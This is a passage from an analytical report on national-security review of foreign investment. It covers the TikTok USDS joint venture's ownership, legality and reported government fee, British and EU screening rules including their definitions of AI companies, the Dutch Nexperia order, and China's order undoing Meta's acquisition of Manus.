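The parties signed in December, and the deal closed on January 22, 2026, one day before the last suspension ran out. The new company is called TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Fortune (2025) gave the ownership from a staff memo by TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew:

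| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that also has stakes in AI developers | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

ByteDance and affiliates of its investors therefore hold half of the company. The venture describes itself as majority American-owned, but Oracle and Silver Lake together hold only 30 percent, so whether the description is accurate depends on who owns the smaller investors. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* names eight of them without giving their shares. They include Michael Dell's investment firm, affiliates of the investment firms Susquehanna and General Atlantic, and the family office of the French entrepreneur Xavier Niel.

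Chew sits on the seven-member board with one director each from Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX and Susquehanna, and an adviser to the investment firm TPG. The seventh member, Raul Fernandez, is an independent director who runs the technology company DXC and chairs the board's security committee. David Scott of MGX also sits on that committee, so an executive of an Emirati firm helps oversee the protection of American data. ByteDance may choose one director but has no place on the committee, according to TechInformed. The venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, and its security chief, Will Farrell, both came from TikTok.

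The joint venture controls American users' data, which Oracle stores in its cloud. It sets the rules for removing videos, reviews the source code with Oracle's help, and retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. ByteDance's American subsidiaries also continue to run e-commerce, advertising and marketing, and to keep the American app connected to TikTok elsewhere ("global product interoperability").

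### Who controls the app

The first condition for a qualified divestiture is an end to foreign adversary control. ByteDance holds 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent limit. Other investors from adversary countries count towards the same limit, so a small Chinese stake in one of the other funds could in principle breach it. Outsiders can't check this because the closing announcement doesn't list the funds' own backers.

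A smaller stake would still fail the test if ByteDance directed the venture. The strongest challenge to the deal on this and other points comes from Brendan Ballou of the Public Integrity Project, a lawyer for three people suing Trump over it. Ballou (2026), in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, argues that Chew's seat lets a ByteDance executive influence budgets, senior appointments and strategy. It does, but Chew has one vote in seven. CFIUS's regulation treats a similar position, a 13 percent stake with one of seven board seats, as short of control. The administration has the better argument on the shares and the board alone.

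The government's lawyers made that argument most fully in a dispute over a different law. A 2022 act bans TikTok from federal employees' official devices, along with any successor app "developed or provided by" ByteDance or a company it owns. In *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that owning a company means having a controlling stake in it. The lawyers reasoned that few people would say a small shareholder owns Meta, but they might say that Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the votes, does.

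Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) replied that Congress had banned TikTok by name, that ByteDance still owned a significant stake, and that users had never needed to download a new app. The department's answer on ownership is reasonable, but its treatment of "developed or provided" is weaker. The department reasoned that ByteDance had not developed the current app because the joint venture was retraining the algorithm. Retraining changes what an algorithm has learned from data, but most of the surrounding software can stay as ByteDance wrote it. Apple and Google also listed a ByteDance subsidiary as the app's publisher, according to Ballou.

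The department relied on a letter from the joint venture's general counsel for its facts. The department described the venture as wholly controlled by American interests, although it had just named MGX as one of three managing investors. The White House budget office accepted the opinion. On August 10, 2026, Vought (2026) told agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that employees could use TikTok on government devices again.

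### The ties that remain

The second condition, the ban on "any operational relationship" with ByteDance, including over the algorithm and data, is harder to meet. In the September order, Trump found that the deal met this condition because the joint venture would operate the algorithm and code, and security partners would monitor all software updates and retrain the models. He did not mention a licence. The administration's best argument is that a licence can be a one-time transfer. If ByteDance hands over a copy of the algorithm and the venture then runs, retrains and changes it alone, the two companies are not cooperating in its operation, even though ByteDance still owns the algorithm.

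Markey argued that the licence is exactly the kind of continuing relationship Congress meant to prohibit, though he wrote more cautiously that the deal violated "the spirit, if not the letter" of the law. Whether the licence breaks the law probably depends on contract terms that neither side has published, especially whether ByteDance supplies new versions of the code and can withdraw the licence. The public evidence suggests that ByteDance still supplies new code. The venture promises to review source code "on an ongoing basis", and Markey asked Oracle separate questions about the original code and later updates.

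TikTok's lawyers also gave the critics an argument when they challenged the Act in 2024. They told the court that new engineers would need years to learn the source code and would need ByteDance's software tools, "which the Act prohibits". TikTok had reason to exaggerate, because it wanted the judges to believe that a sale was impossible. But if the claim was even partly true, the joint venture could hardly have become self-sufficient by January 2026.

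The advertising arrangement is a clearer problem, because the joint venture announced it. ByteDance subsidiaries run the advertising, marketing and e-commerce on the app, although the Act bans "any" operational relationship between them and TikTok's American operations. Exempting these businesses because they are separate and were never part of the sale would strain the Act's wording, especially since TikTok's American operations earn their money largely from advertising. Trump's order does not explain how the arrangement complies.

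The joint venture told the government that ByteDance's staff may not "directly" access or retrieve data from the protected American systems. Ballou's third client, a former ByteDance employee who is suing under a pseudonym, says the venture's inexperienced data scientists work with colleagues at ByteDance, some of them in China, to write searches of American data, and that the results often go back to ByteDance for testing and for its advertising and e-commerce work. Both statements could be true, since ByteDance would then receive aggregated results without entering the system itself. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are accurate, the companies would have trouble denying that they share data.

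Much of the deal resembles Project Texas, the plan the Biden administration rejected. Oracle again stores the data and helps inspect the code, and the venture grew out of the same TikTok U.S. Data Security unit. Officials had doubted that Oracle could find a hidden violation in so much code, and nobody has publicly explained why it could do so now. Markey raised the possibility of China hiding malicious code in an urgent security patch.

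The main improvement is that most of the board no longer answers to ByteDance. Directors from Oracle or Silver Lake have less reason to conceal a breach than ByteDance's managers would have had, which partly answers the old objection that the government would have to trust ByteDance. The new board does less to reduce the dependence on ByteDance's software, which Congress wrote the second condition to end.

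Chinese officials had suggested that licensing the algorithm could help the deal win their approval, according to KVIA, and Trump publicly thanked President Xi Jinping for approving the deal. China may therefore have made the licence a condition of any sale, even though the licence is what makes compliance with the Act most doubtful. The Act makes no exception for such a condition, and the appeals court had already refused to treat China's export controls as a reason to spare TikTok.

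### The buyers and the fee

The Act does not give the president the power to pick the buyer, but an owner whose app stays available only because the president isn't enforcing a ban has little choice about whom to sell to.

Ballou's petition describes how a rival bid failed. Frank McCourt, an American businessman, offered $20 billion for TikTok's American assets, and Biden officials had told him informally that his plan complied with the law. Between February and April 2025, Vance's office told McCourt's group that it would not consider the bid. The White House also made clear that the government, rather than ByteDance, would choose the new owner, and the group heard that Trump was assembling his own consortium. This account comes largely from the losing bidder. In the order, Trump wrote only that a plan had been "presented" to him after extensive negotiations.

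The winning group of investors changed. In September 2025, OPB's *Trump’s TikTok deal payment criticized as ‘shakedown scheme’ by experts* (2025) named the Murdoch family and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the investors, but neither appears in the January announcement.

Several of the final buyers had ties to Trump. CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* lists a fundraiser at the home of Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, and donations to pro-Trump political committees by the leaders of Susquehanna and General Atlantic. MGX had paid for an investment with $2 billion of a cryptocurrency issued by a Trump family company. None of this proves that Trump chose the buyers in return for money, but there was no open auction that could have shown he chose them for another reason.

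The deal valued the American business at about $14 billion, a source confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2025). Ballou cites analysts who had estimated $40 billion to $50 billion. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because a company that must license its algorithm and leaves advertising to its former parent is worth less than one that owns everything. But that explanation would strengthen the argument that the separation was incomplete.

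The price may also have been low because the buyers had agreed to pay the government. In September 2025, an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the talks told OPB that the administration had asked the investors for a payment "in the low billions" and that none had objected. PYMNTS reported that Trump spoke of a "tremendous fee-plus". On March 13, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported a much larger payment, about $10 billion. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Trump administration to receive $10B fee for its role*, the *Journal*'s sources said that the investors had paid the Treasury $2.5 billion at closing and would pay more later, on top of the capital they put into the business.

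If the reported fee is right, it equals about 70 percent of the venture's stated value. The two would total $24 billion, more than McCourt had offered, but a large share would go to the Treasury instead of ByteDance. The evidence for some kind of payment is good, since Trump spoke of one publicly, but the details of the amount and the instalments come from anonymous sources.

The September order does not mention a fee, and the Act does not make a payment to the government a condition of a sale. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on March 17. He objected to extracting "financial concessions" as a condition of using government power, according to his office's summary of the letter, *Warner Demands Answers on $10 Billion TikTok Deal* (2026). Shepardson reported for Reuters that Warner also asked what legal authority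 the deal rested on, how officials had arrived at $10 billion, whether Trump was directly involved, and how the government would use the money. Federal agencies generally cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The people involved were keeping silent, according to Axios' *New questions arise over TikTok sale* (2026).

### Oversight and the lawsuit

Congress has learned little more about the safeguards. On May 29, 2026, four months after closing, Markey wrote to Oracle and the joint venture to ask whether anyone had finished reviewing the original code, which models the venture would retrain, and when it would start using them. Oracle had already refused his staff's repeated requests for a briefing. No public evidence has emerged that China used TikTok for mass data collection or propaganda in the United States, according to Michigan Public (2026), though security experts consider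 the fear reasonable.

Ballou filed his lawsuit, *Tan v. Trump*, in the D.C. Circuit on March 5, 2026. His first two clients were software engineers in California who own shares in Meta and in Google's parent company, Alphabet. They asked the court to declare the delays and the approval unlawful and to order the Attorney General to investigate violations.

Their claim to have lost money is weak. On the day Trump approved the framework, Alphabet's shares fell by about 0.5 percent and Meta's by 1.5 percent. Alphabet's fell by 0.7 percent the day after the deal closed. Share prices often move that much for no clear reason, and the government argues that shareholders cannot sue over harm to a company in any case. One of the engineers also uses TikTok and says that ByteDance can access his data, which is a more direct injury if he can show it. The former employee, who joined in April, says he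 lost his job because of the deal and that it lowered the value of his ByteDance stock. McCourt's group, which had the clearest loss, is not a party.

The government also says the lawsuit came too late. The Act gives challengers 90 days to sue, and the government counts from the order of September 25, 2025, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* explains. By that count, the deadline was December 24, about four weeks before the sale closed and before anyone could see the final terms. The petitioners count from January 22, when Trump announced that the deal was complete. They have a good argument, because in September he approved the sale only on the condition that the parties later sign the contracts.

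On July 20, 2026, the court declined to dismiss the case immediately and left the government's objections to the judges who will hear it in full. By mid-November, the court had not ruled on whether the petitioners may sue or whether the sale complied with the Act.

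## Review in Britain and the European Union, 2019 to 2026

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, so a buyer could not escape review by moving its legal home to Britain, as Broadcom tried to do in the United States. In the European Union, each member state reviews deals under its own law, and a regulation adopted in June 2026 sets the minimum those laws must cover.

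### What the British Act covers

The Act took effect on January 4, 2022. Before then, ministers reviewed takeovers for security risks under merger law, which generally covered only deals above a certain size. The Act has no minimum deal value. Officials in the Investment Security Unit examine the deals, and a minister decides.

A buyer must notify the government and wait for clearance if the target does certain kinds of work in Britain in any of 17 sectors, including artificial intelligence, defence, energy, communications and quantum technologies. The duty applies when the buyer's shares or votes rise above 25 percent, above 50 percent, or to 75 percent or more. It also applies if the buyer gains enough votes to pass or block any class of company resolution. An investor that goes from 45 to 55 percent must therefore notify the government, even if it did so for its first purchase.

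These thresholds are easier to apply than the American definition of control, but they leave out some influential small stakes. An investor who buys 15 percent of a company and gets a board seat usually does not have to notify the government. A minister can still review the purchase if it gives the investor material influence over the company's policy.

Under British law, a purchase completed without the required clearance is void and has no legal effect, whereas under American law the buyer owns the company until it is forced to sell. A buyer that failed to notify the British government can apply for retrospective validation, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the government's annual report. The buyer also risks a penalty of up to £10 million or 5 percent of turnover, whichever is higher.

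The government has never imposed that penalty for a failure to notify. It found 43 such failures in the year to March 2026 and accepted assurances that they would not happen again. The threat of a void purchase probably has more effect, since a bank or a later buyer will want proof of ownership. It is less clear what a void purchase means for shares in a company formed under another country's law.

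For deals outside the mandatory rules, companies can notify voluntarily or risk a later review. A minister can call in a deal for a full assessment up to five years after it closes, but must do so within six months of learning about it. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer ignored a duty to notify. The assessment lasts 30 working days, which the minister can extend by another 45. Any further extension needs the buyer's consent.

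The minister can then clear the deal or make a final order that imposes conditions on it, blocks it or undoes it. To make an order, the minister must reasonably conclude that a risk to national security probably exists and that the order is necessary and proportionate. This test is stricter than the American statute's "might", though the British Act also doesn't define national security.

### Code, licences and companies abroad

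The British Act also covers purchases of assets, including land, equipment, and ideas or information with economic value, such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. Buyers don't have to notify the government of these purchases, but a minister can call one in for review if the buyer gains the use of the asset or more control over how others use it.

Ministers can block a technology licence under the Act, so universities have to consider the British rules. The first deal ministers prohibited, in July 2022, would have licensed image-sensing technology from the University of Manchester to a Chinese company. In August 2026, the government published a decision on a Norwegian company's purchase of chipmaking patent applications and know-how from the University of Birmingham (Cabinet Office, *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property*, 2026).

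British review also covers foreign companies that operate in the United Kingdom or supply customers there, and foreign assets used in connection with such business. Ministers could therefore call in the sale of an American AI developer with British customers, though they might struggle to enforce an order against owners and assets abroad.

### The forced sale of Newport Wafer Fab

Parliament let ministers call in deals that had closed as far back as November 12, 2020, more than a year before the Act took effect. One of these was Nexperia's purchase of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in South Wales. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, already held 14 percent of the factory and bought the other 86 percent on July 5, 2021.

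Business Secretary Kwasi Kwarteng called in the purchase in May 2022. On November 16, a later business secretary, Grant Shapps, ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the factory. His published notice gave two reasons:

- The factory might return to work on compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements and have military uses, and the resulting know-how could undermine British capabilities.
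- The site could give Nexperia access to expertise in a nearby cluster of semiconductor companies, and its links with them might keep the cluster out of future national security projects.

Both reasons concerned what might happen later. Nexperia said it had offered to stay out of compound semiconductors and to give the government a role in managing the factory, and accused ministers of ignoring these offers. A ban on compound semiconductor work would have dealt with much of the first concern, and inspectors could have checked compliance fairly easily. It would have done little about the second, because the neighbouring companies might still have lost defence work while a Chinese-owned company ran the factory.

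The government left Nexperia to find a buyer. The order set a process for the sale and a deadline, which ministers did not publish. Disobeying a final order is a crime, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order. In November 2023, Nexperia agreed to sell the factory to the American chipmaker Vishay for $177 million. Vishay needed clearance under the same Act and completed the purchase on March 5, 2024.

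The sale closed nearly 16 months after the order and two years and eight months after Nexperia took full control. After a forced sale, the former owner's engineers still know what they learned while it owned the company. The risk that Shapps described was mostly about future work, so the delay may have done less harm here than it would have at a company that already had valuable secrets when it was bought.

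### LetterOne in court

Unlike a US president's findings, a British minister's decision to make a final order is open to review in court, and the owner has 28 days to file a challenge. LetterOne, a Luxembourg investment company founded by Mikhail Fridman and other Russian businessmen, was the first to take one to a full judgment.

In January 2021, LetterOne bought a broadband company, later renamed Upp, that was building a fibre network in eastern England. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Britain imposed sanctions on Fridman and his co-founder Petr Aven. LetterOne said the two men no longer had any role in running the company. In December 2022, Shapps nevertheless ordered it to sell all of Upp, citing LetterOne's ultimate owners and Upp's expanding network. LetterOne sold Upp to the telecoms company Virgin Media O2 in 2023 while continuing its lawsuit.

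LetterOne argued that the government's procedure was unfair and that a forced sale interfered disproportionately with its property rights under the European Convention on Human Rights. The High Court rejected the claim in November 2024. The judge considered both arguments but gave ministers wide latitude in assessing the security risk, as judges had in earlier British cases.

This latitude weakens the proportionality test. A court can ask whether conditions would have been enough, but the answer depends on how serious the risk is and whether the government can trust the owner to comply. If judges largely accept the minister's view on both, they will rarely find a sale disproportionate. LetterOne could make a broader legal argument than Ralls could in the United States, but neither company kept its business.

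### Who faces review in Britain

The British government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 31, 2026, up from 1,143 the year before, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) divides them into 1,135 mandatory notifications, 147 voluntary ones and 42 applications for retrospective validation.

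Ministers called in 60 deals. The law firm Bristows counts 54 that the parties had notified and six that officials found by monitoring the market. Nine deals ended in a final order, down from 17 a year earlier. Ministers allowed eight of the nine with conditions and prohibited one. Companies abandoned four more deals after a call-in, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime*.

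The prohibited deal would have moved assets of Versarien, a British company that works with the thin carbon material graphene, into a joint venture with a Chinese company, Anhui Boundary. The public knows little about the four abandoned deals because the government has to publish a notice when it makes a final order, but nothing before then, according to the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). As in the United States, a buyer that withdraws in time can keep its case out of the public record.

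Most of the buyers were British. The figures below, from White & Case and Goodwin, add up to more than the total because one deal can involve buyers from several countries.

| Buyer's origin | Share of notifications | Share of call-ins | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 72% | 52% | 5 |
| United States | 28% | 23% | 2 |
| China | 2% | 30% | 3 |

The law treats these buyers alike, but Chinese buyers are far more likely than British ones to have a deal called in for a full assessment. The percentages imply about 31 call-ins and some 950 notifications for British buyers, or roughly 3 percent, compared with about 18 call-ins and only some 26 notifications for Chinese buyers. A few of those 18 call-ins may have concerned deals that nobody notified.

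Reviewing British buyers still makes sense for some risks, because a British owner can close a factory or cut off a product as easily as a foreign one. In 2022, the British private equity firm Epiris had to accept conditions when it bought Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, Dan Spacie's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites this case as an example of concern that Britain might lose assured access to an important capability. Reviewing domestic buyers also addresses Freshfields' objection to the Broadcom order, since a buyer that plans to cut research faces the same law whatever its nationality.

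The drawback is a large number of filings about harmless deals. Officials cleared more than 95 percent of the notifications they reviewed without a call-in. They met the 30-working-day deadline every time, but that period starts only when they accept a notification. Goodwin reports that acceptance took 11 working days on average, up from four in 2022/23.

It is hard to tell whether the fall in final orders means ministers have become more lenient. Spacie found that officials called in 4.4 or 4.5 percent of reviewed notifications in each of the last three years, so scrutiny barely changed. Goodwin suggests that companies may be avoiding risky deals or that the rules catch too many safe ones, and both could be true.

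In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government announced that the Investment Security Unit would move from the Cabinet Office to the business department. Business ministers had decided cases until 2023, and by then had ordered the owners of Newport and Upp to sell them. The department also tries to attract investment, so it may find it harder to turn investors away.

### Britain's definition of an AI company

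Not every company that uses AI falls within the mandatory sector. Under the 2021 regulations, the target must research AI, or develop or produce goods, software or technology that use it, for at least one of three purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

The definition predates the boom in general-purpose chatbots, and its breadth depends on how one reads the purposes. The sale of a company that adapts a camera system to count shop visitors may require notification. A language model developer must consider whether any of its work, such as finding software flaws, counts as cyber security.

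In July 2025, the government proposed to leave out companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in their internal work and to add some developers, including those that create or improve AI capabilities. Several of the 25 responses on the AI rules warned that the draft would still cover routine business, and some suggested a threshold based on computing power.

The UK government announced its decision on March 12, 2026, in the *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). It will focus the main test on companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. Companies that use licensed third-party systems, or use AI for routine business, will generally not have to notify. The government will also exclude some modifications and tests that companies carry out when they deploy a system, and reconsider which kinds of testing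 are directly linked to national security.

Ministers described this as a narrowing of the rules, which it is for a bank or retailer that uses AI. It could widen the rules for developers, because a test based on creating AI systems may cover general-purpose work that fits none of the three existing purposes. The effect on developers depends on the final wording of the definition, which the UK Government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* described as unfinished.

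The old definition remains in force until secondary legislation replaces it. In July 2026 the government still intended to lay that legislation before Parliament, and on September 28 Spacie described the sector changes as subject to it. Even after the change, a minister will be able to call in the purchase of an AI company for review when notification isn't mandatory.

### From cooperation to mandatory review in the EU

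Regulation 2019/452, the EU's first on foreign investment review, created a system for sharing information but did not require any member state to review investments. A member state that reviewed a deal told the others and the European Commission, which could respond with comments or an opinion. The reviewing state had to give these due consideration, but it made the final decision.

A buyer could therefore enter the EU's single market through a country with weak rules or none. Greece adopted a review law only in May 2025, and Croatia and Cyprus still had none when negotiations on a replacement began that June, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026).

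In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed another gap in the 2019 rules. Hungary had blocked the local subsidiary of Xella, a building materials group with a parent company in Bermuda, from buying a Hungarian quarry. The court held that the 2019 regulation did not cover the purchase because the buyer was an EU company. It also found that a local supply of gravel and sand was not important enough to justify restricting EU companies' freedom to do business across borders.

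The European Union's new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on July 16, 2026. Its main rules apply from January 17, 2028, and deals that close by that date stay under the old system. Every member state must then have a review law, though 26 of the 27 already had one before Cyprus's law was due to take effect in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. The larger change is that all 27 must require advance approval for foreign investments in the same list of sensitive companies.

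The EU's new rules cover investments by a company inside the EU if a person or entity from outside the EU directly or indirectly controls it. If an American group's Irish subsidiary buys a German chip designer, Germany must treat the deal as a foreign investment. The rules do not cover purchases by a Dutch company with no such controller, whereas Britain reviews domestic buyers too.

The investment must also give the buyer an effective part in managing or controlling the target. There is no fixed percentage for this, so a minority investor may qualify if its votes, board seats or contracts let it materially affect the company's decisions. A purely financial stake does not qualify. Member states may set their own voting thresholds, so an investor could still need approval in one country but not in another.

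**AI targets.** Advance approval is mandatory if a company established in a member state researches or develops certain AI technologies. The regulation borrows its definitions from the EU's AI Act and covers technology or know-how for two groups:

- general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for developing space or defence applications
- general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systems based on them

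A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. It has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The AI Act presumes a model has these capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk. Developers of the most capable models clearly belong in the systemic-risk group.

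The words "systems based on such models" make the rule much broader. It appears to cover a small start-up in Lyon that develops a legal assistant on top of a frontier model, even if the product has nothing to do with security. A law firm that only uses the assistant falls outside the rule, because it neither researches nor develops the technology. The EU's text seems to include any company that builds a product with someone else's system, whereas Britain plans to exclude many companies that use one. The Commission has promised guidelines, which may narrow this reading.

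The mandatory list also leaves some of the issues raised in the TikTok dispute to individual states. The European Parliament wanted to add media companies, but the final text does not require states to review purchases of them. But a state that does review a deal must consider its effect on media freedom, including social media platforms that could be used for large-scale disinformation.

A member state may take up to 45 days after a complete filing for its first review. If it then opens a full investigation, the regulation sets no deadline for finishing it. States must share certain cases, such as sensitive purchases by investors that a foreign government controls, with the other states and the Commission. The Commission can recommend conditions or warn that a deal endangers several countries, but the state where the target is established decides, and it must explain why if it disagrees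 with the Commission.

The European Parliament wanted the Commission to decide cases affecting more than one country, but the national governments refused. Their position is understandable, because the EU treaties leave national security to each state. But the country that hosts the target company gets the jobs and investment, while other countries may share the risk. Requiring the host country to explain its decision gives the others information and a chance to apply pressure, but no way to stop the deal.

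National governments face a legal limit that a US president does not. Any restriction must address a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The state may prohibit or undo a deal only if no milder measure would adequately address the threat, and the company must be able to respond before the decision and challenge it in court afterwards.

### The Dutch order at Nexperia

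In September 2025 the Dutch government used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for keeping essential goods available in an emergency, to restrain Nexperia, the company that Britain had ordered to sell its Newport factory. No minister had used the act before. The government could not undo Wingtech's 2019 takeover of Nexperia under the Dutch investment review law, which reaches back only to purchases from September 2020 onwards.

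On September 30, Economy Minister Vincent Karremans ordered Nexperia not to move or change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for one year without his permission. He cited serious problems in the company's management and feared that Europe would lose technology and production capacity. Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, kept its shares, and the company could continue normal production.

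A specialised business court in Amsterdam also intervened, under company law. In early October, at the request of other Nexperia executives, it suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. It appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The executives had accused Zhang of ordering far more silicon wafers than Nexperia needed from another company he owned. The court could examine this dispute over conflicts of interest without deciding whether Chinese ownership was dangerous.

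On September 29, the United States extended its export restrictions on Wingtech to companies at least half owned by Wingtech, including Nexperia. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. Karremans denied acting under American pressure. Given the timing, the restrictions very likely played some part, though the allegations against Zhang gave the Dutch a separate reason to act.

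China responded on October 4 by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made many of its chips in Europe but sent about 70 percent of them to China for packaging. Carmakers around the world relied on these cheap, simple chips, and Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico. Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff to follow local management instead of the Dutch headquarters, which then stopped sending the unit wafers.

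After Trump and Xi met on October 30, 2025, China began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it, and called the suspension a gesture of goodwill. Wingtech did not regain control, because the court's separate measures remained in place. Nexperia's European and Chinese operations were still in conflict.

The order gave the government a quick way to stop assets from leaving the Netherlands, but it could not make the Chinese factory keep packaging chips. That factory turned out to be China's best means of retaliation. A forced sale of the Dutch company would have had the same problem.

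The new EU regulation would not have closed the legal gap, because it excludes deals completed before it takes effect. It also gives governments no general power to act against an owner whose conduct becomes worrying years after a lawful purchase. Even if Britain's Act had covered deals from 2019, its five-year call-in period would have expired by September 2025.

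## China's review powers and the order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

In October 2025, China used export controls to stop Nexperia's chips from leaving the country, in retaliation for the Dutch order. In April 2026, it used foreign investment review to make Meta, the American owner of Facebook, give up Manus, a Singapore-based company that Meta had bought four months earlier for about $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little human input.

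### Merger approval and export licences

China's earlier influence over foreign technology deals came mostly from laws with other purposes. Companies planning a large merger usually need approval from the competition authority wherever they have enough sales, even if neither company is local. In 2001, the European Commission blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after the US Justice Department had asked for only limited changes. That ended the merger worldwide, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis for the legal publisher Chambers.

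Qualcomm needed similar approvals from nine authorities to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP for about $44 billion. All but China's had agreed by the companies' deadline of July 25, 2018, so Qualcomm dropped the purchase and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee. China and the United States were imposing tariffs on each other that summer, though Chinese officials said the case concerned only competition. China never issued a refusal, so Qualcomm had no decision to challenge and no reasoning was published for outsiders to check.

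In August 2020, two weeks after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for recommending personalised content to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance could still agree to a sale, but it needed a licence from Beijing to transfer its recommendation algorithm.

### The review measures of 2021

China's investment review is broader than its merger law, which applies only to companies with enough sales in China, and its export controls, which apply only to listed technologies. The Ministry of Commerce and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, issued the current rules, the *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), which took effect on January 18, 2021. An office inside the NDRC runs the reviews, and the two agencies lead the work jointly.

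The office can review any foreign investment in China that affects or could affect national security. This includes new businesses set up by foreigners, which CFIUS generally can't review. Investors must file in advance if they put money into the arms industry or build near military sites, however small their stake. They must also file before gaining actual control of a company in an "important" sector that bears on national security, such as information technology, internet services or "key technologies".

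An investor with half of the equity always has actual control. A smaller investor has actual control if votes or other arrangements give it major influence over, for example, business decisions, staff, finances or technology. This resembles the American definition of control. But the American rules rely on detailed export-control lists, while the Measures don't define key technologies, so an AI company may find it hard to tell whether a foreign investor has to file.

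The office has 15 working days to decide whether to open a review and 30 more for an ordinary review. A special review takes another 60, and the office can extend this without a fixed limit. The parties have to wait for the decision before investing. If they have already invested, the office can order them to sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the investment. Anyone, including a rival company, can propose a review, and the Measures set no deadline for reviewing past investments.

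Under China's Foreign Investment Law, the office's decision is final, and a company cannot ask officials to reconsider it or challenge it in court. The Measures require the office to notify the parties in writing, but not to give reasons. By contrast, Ralls won a right to see the unclassified evidence against it, and LetterOne got a full hearing in a British court.

The Chambers author argues that companies should concentrate on the period before the decision, when they can consult officials, change the deal or offer conditions. Such bargaining often decides CFIUS cases too. In China, however, companies must bargain knowing that no court will examine how officials treated them.

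### Manus moves to Singapore

Xiao Hong, the founder of Manus, had been building software companies in China since about 2015. Engineers at one of them, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, developed an early version of the agent, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chambers cites. A related company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., appeared in Singapore around 2023, and Google's app store lists that company as the developer.

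Manus launched in March 2025. That spring, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment and received a board seat. In mid-2025, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. It also closed most of its operations in China and cut jobs, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). By December, it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

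Manus announced on December 29, 2025 that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta planned to use Manus's agents in its own products. According to Fortune (2025), Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain after the deal.

Meta's purchase of Manus had closed in December, and Meta had already integrated Manus's operations when Beijing ordered the deal undone, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Meta apparently did not believe it needed Beijing's approval. Some later reports incorrectly describe Beijing as blocking a planned acquisition.

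### The inquiry and the order

On January 8, 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would work with other agencies to assess the deal. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (Zhang, 2026) lists the rules involved, on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. At this point, officials seemed at least as interested in what Manus had taken out of China as in Meta's purchase.

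In March, officials called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing. Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that China then barred both men from leaving the country. The *Wall Street Journal* described the restriction as guidance rather than a formal exit ban. The difference may have meant little to the two founders, since ignoring such guidance would have been risky. The Commerce Ministry said on April 2 that it was not aware of the matter. The founders' former employees kept working at Meta's Singapore offices. Meta said the deal had met all legal requirements and that it expected a good outcome.

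On April 27, the NDRC published a one-sentence decision. The review office prohibited "foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The decision did not name Meta, give a reason or set a deadline, although the Measures require the office to set one for undoing a completed investment.

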